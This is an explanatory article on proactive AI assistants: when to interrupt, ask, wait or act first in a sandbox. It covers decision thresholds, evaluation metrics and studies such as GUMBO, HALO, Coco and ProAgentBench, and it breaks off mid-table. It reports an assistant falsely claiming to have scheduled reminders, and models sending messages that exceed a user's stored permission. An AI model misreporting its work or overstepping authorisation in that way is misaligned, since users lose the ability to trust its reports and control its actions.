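$$p > \frac{C_{FP}+\eta}{B+C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If showing any suggestion carries a penalty of 5, the ordinary-day threshold for the suit search rises from 0.22 to 0.50, and GUMBO would not show the suggestion at 0.4. The penalty applies to welcome suggestions as well, whereas *C_FP* applies only to unwanted ones. This is more realistic, because even a useful list of shops breaks the user's concentration. A high enough penalty can raise the threshold to 1, which also solves the problem of the job interview.

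Someone still has to choose the limit on suggestions, and a user may be better able to do this than to score downsides from 1 to 10. Most people could state a preference such as "no more than five a day."

### Asking the user

At middling probabilities, instead of acting or doing nothing, LookOut asked whether the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz adds asking to the graph as a third line. An unneeded question usually does less harm than an unneeded action, but when the user does want help, asking is usually worse than simply helping. There are therefore two thresholds. The software does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

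For the suit search on an ordinary day, suppose asking has a utility of −1 if the user doesn't need a suit and 5 if they do, since the help arrives after an extra step. The lower threshold is then 0.08 and the upper one 0.50. At *p* = 0.4, asking has an expected utility of 1.4, compared with 0.8 for showing the suggestion. GUMBO's rule would show the suggestion because it doesn't include asking as an option.

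Tang and colleagues explain that a question is valuable insofar as its answer might lead to a better decision. Without asking, GUMBO can achieve an expected utility of at most 0.8 here. If it knew whether the user needed the list, it would show it only when they did, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. The answer is therefore worth up to 2.4, and a question is worth asking if its burden on the user is smaller than that. "Do you have something to wear?" might be worth asking, but "Are you looking forward to the wedding?" would not be unless the answer affected what the assistant did next. A question can also obtain permission, which Tang and colleagues leave out of the calculation because no benefit can make up for missing authorisation.

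One participant in the GUMBO trial suggested that the system check with users when it was unsure of a proposition, but conceded that its unchecked assumptions had eventually led to useful suggestions.

There is a decent argument for leaving questions to the user out of GUMBO. When LookOut acted, it opened a window on top of the user's email, so asking first was clearly less intrusive. GUMBO's suggestions are cards on a page, and the user can ignore a card more easily than a question that expects an answer. Asking would make more sense when one answer could settle several suggestions. For example, if the user is not going to the wedding, the assistant can drop its suggestions about the suits, the flights and the hotel.

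### Waiting

GUMBO's formula gives silence an expected utility of −*p* × *C_FN*, as though a user who doesn't see the suggestion now will never see it. But the wedding is a month away, so the assistant could wait until the paper is finished or until it knows more.

Horvitz had already studied a small version of this problem. He measured how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar and found that the time grew with the length of the message, slowly at first, then faster, before levelling off. LookOut used this curve to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading. It could also learn a separate curve for each user.

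Later work treats waiting as one of the assistant's options. In *PASK* (2026), the model chooses at every step whether to stay silent, explain briefly or give full help that draws on its memory of the user. In Tang and colleagues' framework, the value of silence includes the value of everything the assistant might do later. Suppose the user will discuss clothes with the friend by tomorrow, and GUMBO will see the conversation. Waiting then has an expected utility of 3.2, compared with 0.8 for showing the list today. That is the same utility as getting a truthful answer to a free question. Even if the delay halved the benefit, waiting would be worth 1.6.

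Waiting can also be a mistake. The last suit in the right size may sell today, and the user may book something expensive in the meantime. An assistant therefore needs to estimate how quickly a suggestion loses its value. GUMBO's prompt includes a rating for this, from 1 (immediately obsolete) to 10 (useful in the long term), but the published equations don't use it.

They also include no step for reconsidering a withheld suggestion. If GUMBO withholds the suit search on the deadline day, it might generate the same idea again when the wedding next appears on the screen. But it discards suggestions that resemble earlier ones, and if that filter covers withheld suggestions, GUMBO will never show the idea.

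To calculate the value of waiting in full, GUMBO would have to predict what will appear on the user's screen, how the user will react, and how the harm from missed help and unwanted offers will change. Fu and colleagues treat this harm as fixed, which they admit is unrealistic. Missed help does more harm as a deadline approaches, and an unwanted offer does less when the user is visibly stuck. Fu and colleagues say it is hard to vary the harm over time because the length of the user's current task is unknown. Tang and colleagues offer their equations as a way of analysing assistants and don't assume that real ones solve them. A simpler approach would be to hold any non-urgent suggestion until the user takes a break. Horvitz's delay worked in much this way and needed only one extra estimate.

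### What a single probability leaves out

GUMBO could have arrived at 0.4 for the suit search in different ways. It might have almost no data on the user's wardrobe and be relying on a general assumption that doctoral students rarely own suits. Or it might have observed the user preparing for ten weddings and renting a suit for four. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an assistant should respond differently depending on why it is uncertain. When it lacks data about the user, it should ask. When the user's choices vary, further questions will not make them predictable, so the assistant may do better to take a reversible action or offer several options. If the uncertainty comes from a faulty sensor, it should wait for another reading.

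When an assistant can only show a suggestion or stay silent, the source of the doubt does not matter, because expected utility depends only on the value of *p*. The source matters once the assistant can also ask or wait, since both are worthwhile only if they can change *p*. An and colleagues' proposal is therefore best understood as an extension of Horvitz's rule, which is how they present it. The proposal also leads to better questions. In their example, a home assistant that knows nothing about the user asks, "Do you usually want the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches your desk?", while one that already knows the user's habits asks whether the user is working on the screen right now.

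Their paper is a vision paper. Its evidence comes from neighbouring fields, such as predicting how pedestrians move, and it doesn't test the idea on people using an assistant. GUMBO would be a reasonable place to try the idea, because it stores the observations behind each proposition and could check whether a guess about the suit rests on the user's own messages or on an assumption about students.

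A better account of uncertainty won't help an assistant that has misunderstood the task. GUMBO could carefully estimate the probability that the user wants a cheap rental without considering that the invitation might ask guests to wear traditional dress, or that the user might be the best man and the couple is renting the suits. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Knowing Isn't Understanding* that proactive systems in general, including Horvitz's approach, have this weakness. These systems choose actions within an assumed description of the task, and low uncertainty within that description doesn't show that the description is right. A question such as "Do you need to rent a suit?" may uncover a preference the user hadn't mentioned, but it assumes that suits are the issue.

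Kaur and colleagues accept that assistants need to weigh the downsides of interrupting, but they object that this leaves out whether the assistant understands the situation well enough to intervene in the first place. They list how to measure that understanding as an open research question. In the meantime, they would have assistants keep their actions easy to reverse when their understanding is weak. Horvitz similarly advises that assistants do less, but do it correctly, when uncertain.

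By that standard, showing a list of shops is a modest step, because the user has read the invitation and can ignore the list. But the users in the Lumière study took even poor advice seriously. A busy guest who trusts GUMBO might rent the suit without checking the dress code.

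## How often assistants choose the right moment

GUMBO's decision rule assumes that some moments are better than others for showing a list of suit shops. Testing whether an assistant finds those moments requires a definition of a good suggestion, and researchers use at least four:

- A need existed. The user had nothing to wear to the wedding.
- The user accepted. They opened the list.
- The user benefited. They were better off than they would have been without the list.
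- Silence was right. The user had already borrowed a suit, and the assistant showed nothing.

A suggestion can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A user with nothing to wear may close the list because a meeting is about to start. Another user, who has already borrowed a suit, may open the list out of curiosity, and a third may rent a suit that breaks the dress code. In an acceptance rate, the first case would be counted as a failure and the other two as successes.

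### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose an assistant checks the screen 100 times in a day, and the user would welcome help at 10 of those moments. The assistant offers help 8 times, and 4 of the offers are welcome. Its precision, the share of its offers that are welcome, is 4/8, or 0.5. Its recall, the share of needs it catches, is 4/10, or 0.4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low:

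$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 + 0.4} = 0.44$$

F1 weights a missed need and an unwanted offer equally. Suppose a user needs help at 10 of 100 moments in a day. An assistant that makes only one offer, which is welcome, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. An assistant that offers help all 100 times also has an F1 of 0.18, though its 90 unwanted offers would make it unbearable to use. Horvitz's rule avoids this problem by giving each kind of error its own weight.

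F1 also leaves out the 86 moments when the assistant was right to stay silent. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, includes them. But the assistant's accuracy here is 90%, the same as a program that never offered anything would score.

The results also depend on how often the user would welcome help. If the user would welcome it at 50 of the 100 moments, an assistant that offers help every time gets an F1 score of 0.67. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader also knows what an assistant that always offers help would score on the same test.

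### GUMBO's trial

In a five-day trial with five participants, the GUMBO app spent the first day building a model of each participant and the other four days showing them suggestions. Participants rated 25% of the suggestions strong or excellent (6 or 7 on a seven-point scale). They labelled 20.69% as being on track but failing in execution. GUMBO often attempted things it could not do, and in one case it reported that it had scheduled reminders when it had no way to schedule them.

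One participant was about to move house. GUMBO had inferred the roommate's identity, the budget and the destination. It planned a schedule backward from the move-in date and found moving services.

Many of GUMBO's weaker suggestions came too late, when the user was just finishing the work or had already finished it. Inferring needs from a screen tends to cause this, because the best evidence that somebody needs help with a task is often that they have started it. The 0.4 confidence that the user needs a suit rises when the user opens three tailors' websites, but by then the user is already searching. A higher confidence threshold would reduce bad guesses but make the timing worse.

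Another participant had been putting off listening to a podcast that an adviser had recommended. GUMBO produced an outline linking it to the participant's research. The participant called the connections "total garbage", but the outline finally got them to listen, and they then spent hours absorbed in work. Despite its poor content, the suggestion was one of the most beneficial in the trial.

Nobody recorded the needs that GUMBO missed, so the trial can't provide a recall or an F1 score. The participants knew the researchers directly or through a mutual acquaintance, so they may have judged GUMBO generously.

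The failures in execution are partly due to the models available in early 2025. In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) gave 17 newer models the mail, chats and documents of a simulated company's employees, which contained 120 outstanding tasks. The weakest models mostly failed to find the tasks, while the strongest found most of them and lost most of their marks in carrying them out. A model's precision in picking out tasks was only weakly related to how well it completed them, so a single rating for "a good suggestion" mixes two abilities. These tasks were also easier to recognise than the need for a suit, since many were requests from colleagues.

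### HALO's 8,000 responses

Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, had people judge both interventions and silence. They built 400 scenarios around 50 fictional people, each with simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and wallet apps, as well as databases and text files. At a chosen point in a scenario, a model sees the events so far, looks up whatever it wants, and then takes one action or none. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models and gave each an action level:

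| Level | What the assistant does | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, observation | Looks things up but does not intervene | Checks the wedding date and waits | 10.5% |
| L1, attention | Points out a need or a useful fact | Shows a list of rental shops | 69.2% |
| L2, preparation | Prepares something without an outside commitment | Drafts a message to a shop | 4.2% |
| L3, execution | Changes the user's commitments or affects the outside world | Sends the message or pays a deposit | 16.1% |

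HALO's levels don't rank quality. GUMBO's search for a suit would be L1, because HALO doesn't count looking things up as an intervention, however long it takes.

The annotators accepted a response if its help was useful, grounded in the evidence, well timed and suitable in scope. They also accepted L0 when restraint was right. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 72.88%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 69.75%. GPT-OSS-20B scored lowest, at 30.38%.

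The most common problem was over-proactivity, or help that comes too early or goes too far. It affected 2,188 of the 3,575 rejected responses (61.20%). Models intervened too early almost three times as often as too late. The pattern held for all four kinds of need in the scenarios: a missing prerequisite (no suit), a blocked activity (the shop's booking page won't load), a risk (the suit may not arrive in time) and an optional benefit (a cheaper flight).

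The 61.20% figure does not measure how often assistants overstep in daily life, because Pei and colleagues designed every scenario to include at least one point where acting would be premature. The models stayed silent in only about a tenth of their responses, and a model that nearly always intervenes will fail at most of the points where it should wait. Qwen3.8-27B never wrongly stayed silent, but only because it almost never stayed silent, and the annotators accepted just 55.13% of its responses.

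In comparisons within two model families, the model that intervened more often scored lower in one family and higher in the other. At 623 moments that both models faced, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 28.89 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gained 5.94 points from accepted interventions but lost 20.71 points from accepted silence, so its overall score was 14.77 points lower. Qwen3.8-27B intervened far more often than the older and smaller Qwen3.5-9B, but scored 14.43 points higher, because the smaller model had been missing needs or giving too little help. Whether an assistant should intervene more therefore depends on which mistakes it currently makes.

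### Thin reminders and excessive executions

Among 991 interventions that the annotators rejected despite suitable timing, 52.81% of the reminders (L1) gave too little help, and 76.28% of the executions (L3) did too much.

The definitions of the levels partly explain this. A reminder leaves the task to the user, so it helps only through the information it contains. "Remember to find a suit" is of little use to someone who already knows they need to, but a shop's name, price and last booking date might be all they need. An execution has effects outside the assistant, so any detail beyond what the user authorised can make it excessive.

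Pei and colleagues give two examples. In a household scenario, an accepted reminder relayed an instruction not to pry at a panel and explained how to request a technician. A rejected reminder from GPT-OSS-20B suggested freeing the panel and gave no usable contact. In a family scenario, the stored permission allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words. Claude Opus 5.5 also found the restriction but added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive.

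Reminders seem to improve when the assistant does more research first. The annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders from models that had read something in the databases or files, compared with 40.8% of the others. Easier cases could explain some of that gap, but a difference of about 9 points remained when Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same point in the same scenario and adjusted for the model. For 69.60% of the thin reminders, another model had produced an acceptable reminder at the same point, so those assistants needed to tell the user more rather than go further on their own.

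A weakness of HALO's verdicts is that only one annotator judged each response. The same person judged all ten models on a given scenario, which makes comparisons between models fairer, but the verdicts still depend on that person's taste. Tastes probably differ, since the two reviewers who checked each scenario before the main study disagreed about whether to approve it in 165 of 400 cases.

### How Coco learns from dismissals and missed needs

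An assistant could also learn its user's taste. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant from researchers at Nvidia and Stanford that builds on GUM. Its Observer Agent is a model that reads recent screenshots along with keyboard and mouse actions. It writes down what the user is doing, what they probably want and why help would or wouldn't be useful, then answers yes or no on whether to help. If the answer is yes, a separate Execution Agent produces the help.

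The user's reaction then becomes training data. If the user engages with the suggestion, Coco keeps the Observer's decision as a good example. If the user rejects it, a model changes the decision in the record to no.

Learning from reactions alone would push the assistant towards silence, because it would learn to offer less from each dismissal and get no feedback on offers it never made. So Coco also looks back through its history for signs of missed needs, such as a user repeating the same operation, getting stuck or turning to an AI tool. It then finds the earliest moment when the need was apparent and changes its decision about offering help at that moment from no to yes. For example, if the user spends Thursday evening asking a chatbot about suit rentals, Coco might decide that it should have offered the list on Monday, when the invitation was open.

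Coco can apply these corrections by using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, or by revising a list of rules in the Observer's prompt. The user can read the rules, which helps when they are wrong.

### OSWorld-Persona

To test this without collecting private screenshots, Shao and colleagues built OSWorld-Persona from recordings of 108 computer tasks. They wrote four personas with different attitudes toward help. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, then labeled whether a given persona would want help at each moment, producing 3,279 labels. They used the earlier labels for training and the later ones for testing.

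Across three models, the average F1 was between 0.12 and 0.19 before adaptation and between 0.35 and 0.48 after it, using the better adaptation method for each model. The table shows the best case, Qwen-3.5-9B with revised rules. The last column gives the F1 of an assistant that offers help at every moment. It is not in the paper but follows from the paper's label counts.

| Persona | Moments when help was wanted | F1 before | F1 after | F1 of constant offers |
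|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation first | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Eager hands-on | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Learning-oriented | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Reserved drafts | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the two personas who want help often. The original model hardly ever offered them help, and adaptation corrected this. F1 barely changed for the two who usually want to be left alone. On average, the adapted Observer does only slightly better than always offering help, and it does worse for three of the four personas.

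Coco still avoids many unwanted interruptions by choosing when to offer help. Constant offers would be wrong at every moment when the user wanted nothing, while the adapted Observer was wrong at about a quarter of them. Before adaptation, this false-alarm rate was under 5%. Shao and colleagues call the increase slight, although for this model it is fivefold. They argue that F1 did not rise just because the Observer offered more help, since precision rose from 0.42 to 0.48 and accuracy from 0.65 to 0.78. The gain in precision supports their argument, but the gain in accuracy is weaker evidence, because offering more help to a persona who wants it 81% of the time raises accuracy almost automatically.

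When Shao and colleagues gave the unadapted model the same persona description that Kimi had used, its F1 was 0.39, compared with 0.48 from learning by example. Examples may convey a preference better than a description does, or the Observer may have learned Kimi's labelling habits, since Kimi produced both the training and the test labels. People reviewed only the moments that Kimi had marked as needing help, so they would not have caught needs that Kimi missed.

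### Ten people for a week

Shao and colleagues also had ten people use Coco on their own computers for a week. To protect privacy, they collected only three kinds of event. They counted a thumbs-up as a correct offer, a thumbs-down or a suggestion closed without being opened as a false alarm, and a request for help while Coco was silent as a missed need. The average F1 from these events rose from 0.199 to 0.515.

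The count of missed needs is a proxy, because it includes only the needs that participants noticed and thought Coco could help with. The main argument for proactive assistants is that people often fail to notice needs an assistant could help with. Suppose that in one day a participant gives four thumbs-up, closes four suggestions unread and makes two requests. The F1 is 0.57. If the participant had six more needs but never thought to mention them, the true F1 is 0.40. The proxy can also penalize Coco for requests that nothing on the screen could have predicted.

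A steady undercount would inflate every day's score without creating an upward trend. But if participants made fewer requests as the week went on, F1 would rise even if Coco's offers got no better. The study can't rule this out because it had no comparison group using a version of Coco that didn't learn. Some of the improvement does look real, though. Six of the ten participants had an F1 of zero on the first day because Coco made no offer they found helpful, and all six later received suggestions they rated helpful.

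The rules Coco learned are at least plausible. In one of the researchers' own deployments, it learned by the second day that a visible "TODO" often meant help was welcome. By the fifth day, it had learned to help when the user was filling in a TODO and stay silent when the user was scrolling through the document to check it.

### ProAgentBench: the moments when people turned to AI

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from real behaviour. It uses recordings of more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, divided into 28,528 events. About a quarter of the events involved an AI tool. The benchmark treats these as the moments when the user needed help, and tests whether models can tell them apart from similar moments when the user did not turn to AI.

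With simple prompting, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most accurate, at 64.4%. Most models offered help almost every time. GPT-4o-mini offered it at 96.2% of the moments when it was needed, but only 52.7% of its offers came at such moments. Its F1 score was 68.1%. Judging from these figures, about half of the test moments called for help, so a model that always offered it would score 66.7%. No prompting method got any model above 71.3%. These are old models, and newer ones may do better.

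Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. The researchers found that the models then tended to imagine future problems instead of assessing what the user needed at that moment, which resembles the premature help in HALO.

Training on real behaviour helped much more. Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 57.3% without training and 62.1% after training on 741 synthetic examples. The same number of real examples raised it to 74.0%. One difference between real and synthetic data is timing. People use AI in bursts, with many requests close together and then long gaps. The researchers measured this with

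$$B = \frac{\sigma - \mu}{\sigma + \mu}$$

where *μ* is the mean gap between requests and *σ* is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly regular requests give −1, randomly timed ones give about 0, and extreme bursts approach 1. Real users scored 0.787. When a language model decided at the same candidate moments whether to use AI, it scored only 0.166. An assistant trained on such simulations would learn to spread its offers too evenly through the day.

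ProAgentBench measures how well a model predicts when people will ask AI for help. Like Coco's count of missed needs, its labels leave out cases where someone needed help but didn't ask for it. If a student struggled with a spreadsheet for an hour and never thought of using AI, the benchmark treats the assistant's silence as correct, even though a proactive assistant is supposed to help in such cases too.

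### Programmers

The best evidence on whether unprompted suggestions help comes from programming. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in a web-based code editor that compared an ordinary chat assistant with versions that also made suggestions unprompted. Programmers completed 12% to 18% more tasks with the proactive versions. But more frequent suggestions halved the share of participants who preferred the proactive assistant to the ordinary one, even though they were still more productive with it.

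The tasks in that experiment were set by the researchers. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, went on to study 15 professional developers doing their normal work over five days. Their tool offered suggestions about code quality at three points, and the developer could engage with an offer, dismiss it or ignore it:

| Moment of the offer | Offers | Engaged | Dismissed |
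|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed (saved a finished set of) changes | 155 | 52% | not given here |
| After an ambiguous request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer declined an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Offers worked best at a natural break. One participant preferred to separate writing code from improving it, and another said offers made after a declined edit were like advertising. These findings support holding the suit search until the user has finished the paper.

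Developers counted as engaging if they opened the chat to see the suggestion. The 52% engagement rate is good evidence about timing but weak evidence about quality, because developers had not yet read the suggestions. After the study, only 27% of participants rated the suggestions reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them, though 66% said the tool helped them finish tasks faster. Kuo and colleagues could not check whether they had worked faster, because the researchers had agreed not to collect anybody's code.

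In the same study, developers took 45.4 seconds on average to respond to a proactive suggestion and 101.4 seconds to one they had requested. This difference may be due mostly to the type of suggestion rather than to proactivity. Most of the proactive suggestions were patches that the developer could apply directly, while 42% of the requested ones were example snippets that needed adapting.

Engagement rates stayed stable over the five days, but the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8. The developers who found the offers most annoying may have stopped using the tool, which would keep the rate up.

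### Simulated users, annotators and real users

Simulated users are convenient because a real person can't sit through thousands of interruptions, but they are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than the people, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback, so AI agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

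Simulated users also object for different reasons than real users do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked at conversations in which an assistant challenged something the user had said. One GPT-based simulator disputed the challenge 21% of the time when the assistant was right and 49% when it was wrong. Real users did so 19% and 24% of the time. If the same holds for unrequested suggestions, which Huang did not test, a simulated guest would be much more likely than a real one to reject a list of shops that ignored the dress code. Three other simulators, however, came close to real users in how much more they pushed back after a challenge than after an endorsement.

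Small models, at least, are not yet a good substitute for human annotators. Pei and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B predict the human verdict on 400 HALO responses. It was right 48.5% of the time, and 56.0% after training on 7,600 other responses. But after training, it got the verdict, timing and intensity all right less often, down from 33.75% to 22.75%.

None of these studies showed the same suggestions to both annotators and real users, so it is harder to say how far the two groups disagree. HALO's annotators had the evidence in front of them and time to study it, and the suggestions didn't interrupt their own work. A user with a deadline might reject a reminder that an annotator would accept. Coco's figures of 0.48 on simulated personas and 0.515 among real users don't establish that the simulation was accurate. The first covers every need that Kimi identified and the second covers only needs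 that people raised themselves, so the similarity may well be a coincidence.

### What acceptance rates cannot show

An assistant can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer offers. If GUMBO made one excellent suggestion a month, its acceptance rate would be 100%, even though it would miss nearly every other chance to help. An assistant may also fail to complete the work after a user accepts its proposal. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), simulated users accepted 78.2% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals, but its success rate was 42.0%.

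Dismissals are just as ambiguous. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) cites earlier work in which developers often dismissed badly timed code completions without reading them. Kuo and colleagues also found in their preliminary interviews that people often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved. Coco would count such a dismissal as evidence against offering help at that moment, which is reasonable. But an assistant that wrongly concluded the user didn't want the help at all might never offer it again.

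Acceptance rates also don't measure whether users would have done as well without the suggestion. A user who opens the list and rents a suit might have found the same shop in five minutes without it. The *Need Help?* experiment could measure benefit because some programmers worked without proactive suggestions. A deployed assistant could make a similar comparison by withholding a random tenth of the low-stakes suggestions that pass its threshold and checking later whether the user managed anyway. This could work for help that people need every day, but it would take a very long time for suit rentals because people rarely need them.

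## Doing the work in a sandbox before the user agrees

"Should I look for a suit to rent?" is harder to answer than it sounds because the user has to guess whether the assistant will find one in the right size, for the right weekend and within the budget. The user can settle most of this at a glance from a list of three shops with prices, which is the main reason to search first and ask for the user's attention afterwards.

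Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* for doing the work first, because people often find it much easier to judge an action by its output than to judge it in advance. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a version of the idea on coding agents. Their system, Caper, runs each command in isolation, records what it did and gives the record to a language model, which either keeps the changes or discards them. A command's text can be a poor guide to its effects. For example, "make clean" deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads.

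The test included 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. Giving the model a prediction of the effects reduced harm, but the model still blocked harmless commands. Giving it the observed effects reduced both harm and the blocking of harmless commands.

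An offer of help can also read the same whether or not its result will be useful. "Search for cheap suit rentals in Chicago" might turn up a $70 suit or three shops that have closed down. Caper used a model to judge file changes, so the size of its improvement may not carry over to a person looking at suits, but the reason for it probably does.

A finished result can also hide a mistake that a question would have exposed. For example, a user who is shown three suit shops may start comparing prices, but if the assistant had first asked "Should I look for a suit?", the user might have replied that a brother was lending them one.

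### When executing first beats asking first

Executing first has its own costs. The assistant spends computing on work that nobody may want, and the user gets something longer than a question to read. Suppose the user's time is worth one cent a second, or $36 an hour:

| Cost in cents | Suit search | Plan for the whole weekend |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: answering a question | 5 | 5 |
| *d*: returning to the subject when the result arrives | 30 | 30 |
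| *c*: computing | 5 | 60 |
| *g*: looking at an unwanted result | 15 | 20 |

If the assistant asks first, the user always has to answer, and with probability *p* wants the work and has to return to it later. If the assistant executes first, the computing and the reading are wasted only when the user didn't want the work. A user who does want it will need the computing and read the result either way, so those costs cancel out. Executing first is better when

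$$a + p\,d > (1-p)(c+g)$$

At *p* = 0.4, the left side is 17 cents for both tasks. The right side is 12 cents for the suit search and 48 cents for the weekend plan, so the assistant should search for suits straight away but ask before planning the weekend. The break-even probability is 0.30 for the suit search and 0.68 for the weekend plan.

Free computing would lower the break-even probability for the suit search only from 0.30 to 0.22, because the user would still have to look at unwanted lists. GUMBO's rate limit allows 480 suggestions a day, which would cost $24 even at five cents each.

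The inequality also assumes that the user's answer wouldn't improve the work. An answer such as "Yes, but I need a long jacket" might prevent a useless search. Executing first is ahead by only 5 cents here, so asking is better if the answer makes the list at least 12.5 cents more valuable to a user who wants one (0.4 × 12.5 = 5), which is a small improvement. The case for executing first is strongest when the assistant already has the details it needs, as GUMBO did with Shaikh's budget.

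### Preparing while the computer is idle

An assistant can cut computing costs by working when nobody is waiting. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models study background material before a question arrived. The models drew inferences that might be useful and rewrote the material to include them. They then needed less reasoning to answer the question from the rewritten version. With the wedding invitation, an assistant could work out in advance that the ceremony is on a Saturday, that the user must collect the suit by Friday and that the flight home leaves before the shop reopens.

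To test this, Lin and colleagues split maths problems into background and a final question, and gave the models the background first. After preparing, most of the models needed about a fifth as much computing at answer time to reach the same accuracy. When the researchers also counted the preparation, and asked ten questions about the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. This assumes that computing while the user waits is ten times as expensive as computing in idle time, which may be realistic for a company with spare chips at night but not for a user who pays the same rate all day. Preparation was less worthwhile with fewer questions per background.

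Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. It slightly reduced accuracy on one set of problems when the model was allowed a lot of reasoning at answer time, possibly because the notes contained distractions. The models were from the GPT-4o and o1 generation, so the exact figures are dated.

*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, a system that also gathers new information in idle time. After each exchange, ProAct predicts what the user may need next and drops any prediction with a confidence below 0.6. It then scores each remaining prediction from 0 to 100 on its relevance to the user, the gap in what the assistant knows, the value the research would add and its timeliness. If the four scores average at least 60, ProAct checks its memory, searches for whatever is missing and writes a short note with its sources.

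Hu and colleagues compared ProAct with an assistant that only responds and with one that searches in idle time without predicting needs. They used 200 synthetic conversations, in which a simulated user skipped any question that the assistant had already answered:

| | Responds only | Undirected search | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until every essential need was met | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Questions the user had to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
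| Share of unsupported claims | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Extra tokens per conversation | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

ProAct reduced turns by 14.8% and questions by 11.7%. It used about 105,000 tokens for each question it avoided asking, while undirected search used about 700,000. Idle computing is therefore of little use without a good guess about what to prepare. Larger search budgets had diminishing returns. Quadrupling the budget raised the share of predictable needs that ProAct anticipated from 25% to 43%, but the number of questions levelled off or fluctuated.

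Preparing material in advance can also make an assistant less helpful. In a conversation about which museum objects to conserve first, the assistant that only responded met all 14 of the user's needs, while ProAct met seven. Hu and colleagues suggest that unrequested material can change the course of a conversation or crowd out the answers the user needs. Their scenarios also favour ProAct because they contain needs that follow predictably from earlier ones. Needs are often less predictable in real life, where many people invited to a wedding never search for a suit.

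### A second check, on the finished result

The prompt GUMBO uses to score a suggestion's benefit contains the suggestion, the related propositions and the observations behind them. It doesn't contain a result, because GUMBO hasn't carried out the suggestion yet. A benefit of 8 for the suit search therefore applies only if the search works, and about a fifth of the suggestions in the trial were on track but failed in execution.

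On an ordinary day, with a benefit of 8, a false-positive penalty of 4 and a probability of 0.4, showing the suit search had an expected utility of 0.8, assuming every search works. If only 80% of searches work, and a failed one annoys everybody, the expected utility falls to 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.16, so the suggestion becomes slightly harmful. If the assistant checked the result and hid the failures, the expected utility would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

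A second check could also use the search results. For example, the suggestion is more urgent than it seemed if only one suit in the right size is left. But if the user has meanwhile told the friend "I'll borrow my brother's suit", the list is no longer useful.

ProAct has a check of this kind. Once it has prepared something, it estimates the value of the material and the cost of interrupting, both on a 100-point scale, and computes

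$$\text{score} = \text{value} - \text{cost} + 50$$

ProAct notifies the user if the score is above 40, but only about the highest-scoring item. It saves other items above 40 for a later reply and stores the rest in memory. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the user has a project review the next day. ProAct sends an outline for the slides, saves a summary of risks for later and stores an agenda without mentioning it. The threshold is oddly generous, because ProAct would interrupt at a score of 41, when the estimated downside of interrupting exceeds the value by 9 points.

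The check must also include the records of which tools ran, not just the assistant's account of what it did. GUMBO falsely reported that it had scheduled reminders. A model that checked only this report would have approved it, but the tool records would have exposed the error.

### What a sandbox limits

Executing before the user agrees is only defensible if a wrong guess does little damage. The sandbox exists to keep the damage small, and it can do so by limiting five things:

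| Limit | What the suit search needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The city, date, size and budget | The user's other files and messages |
| Writing | A temporary file for the list | The user's calendar and documents |
| Network contact | A search engine and the shops' public pages | All other addresses |
| Credentials | None | Logins for email, shops and banks |
| Spending | A few cents of computing | Any payment |

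Giving a program both private data and a network connection is much riskier than giving it either one alone, because it needs both to leak the data. For example, a program that can read all of a user's messages can't send those messages to anyone without a network connection.

Strict limits also make an assistant less useful. Patil and colleagues note that withholding all credentials is a trivial way to make a language model safe, but the model then can't do anything that requires an account. They suggest that users set limits according to the damage they could accept. Somebody might tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the assistant to have access to their bank account.

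### Five kinds of sandbox

These limits can come from quite different mechanisms, and one assistant may combine several of them:

| Kind | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted tool list | Anything the tools can't do. Without a tool for ordering, the assistant can't order a suit. | The real files and accounts that the tools do reach |
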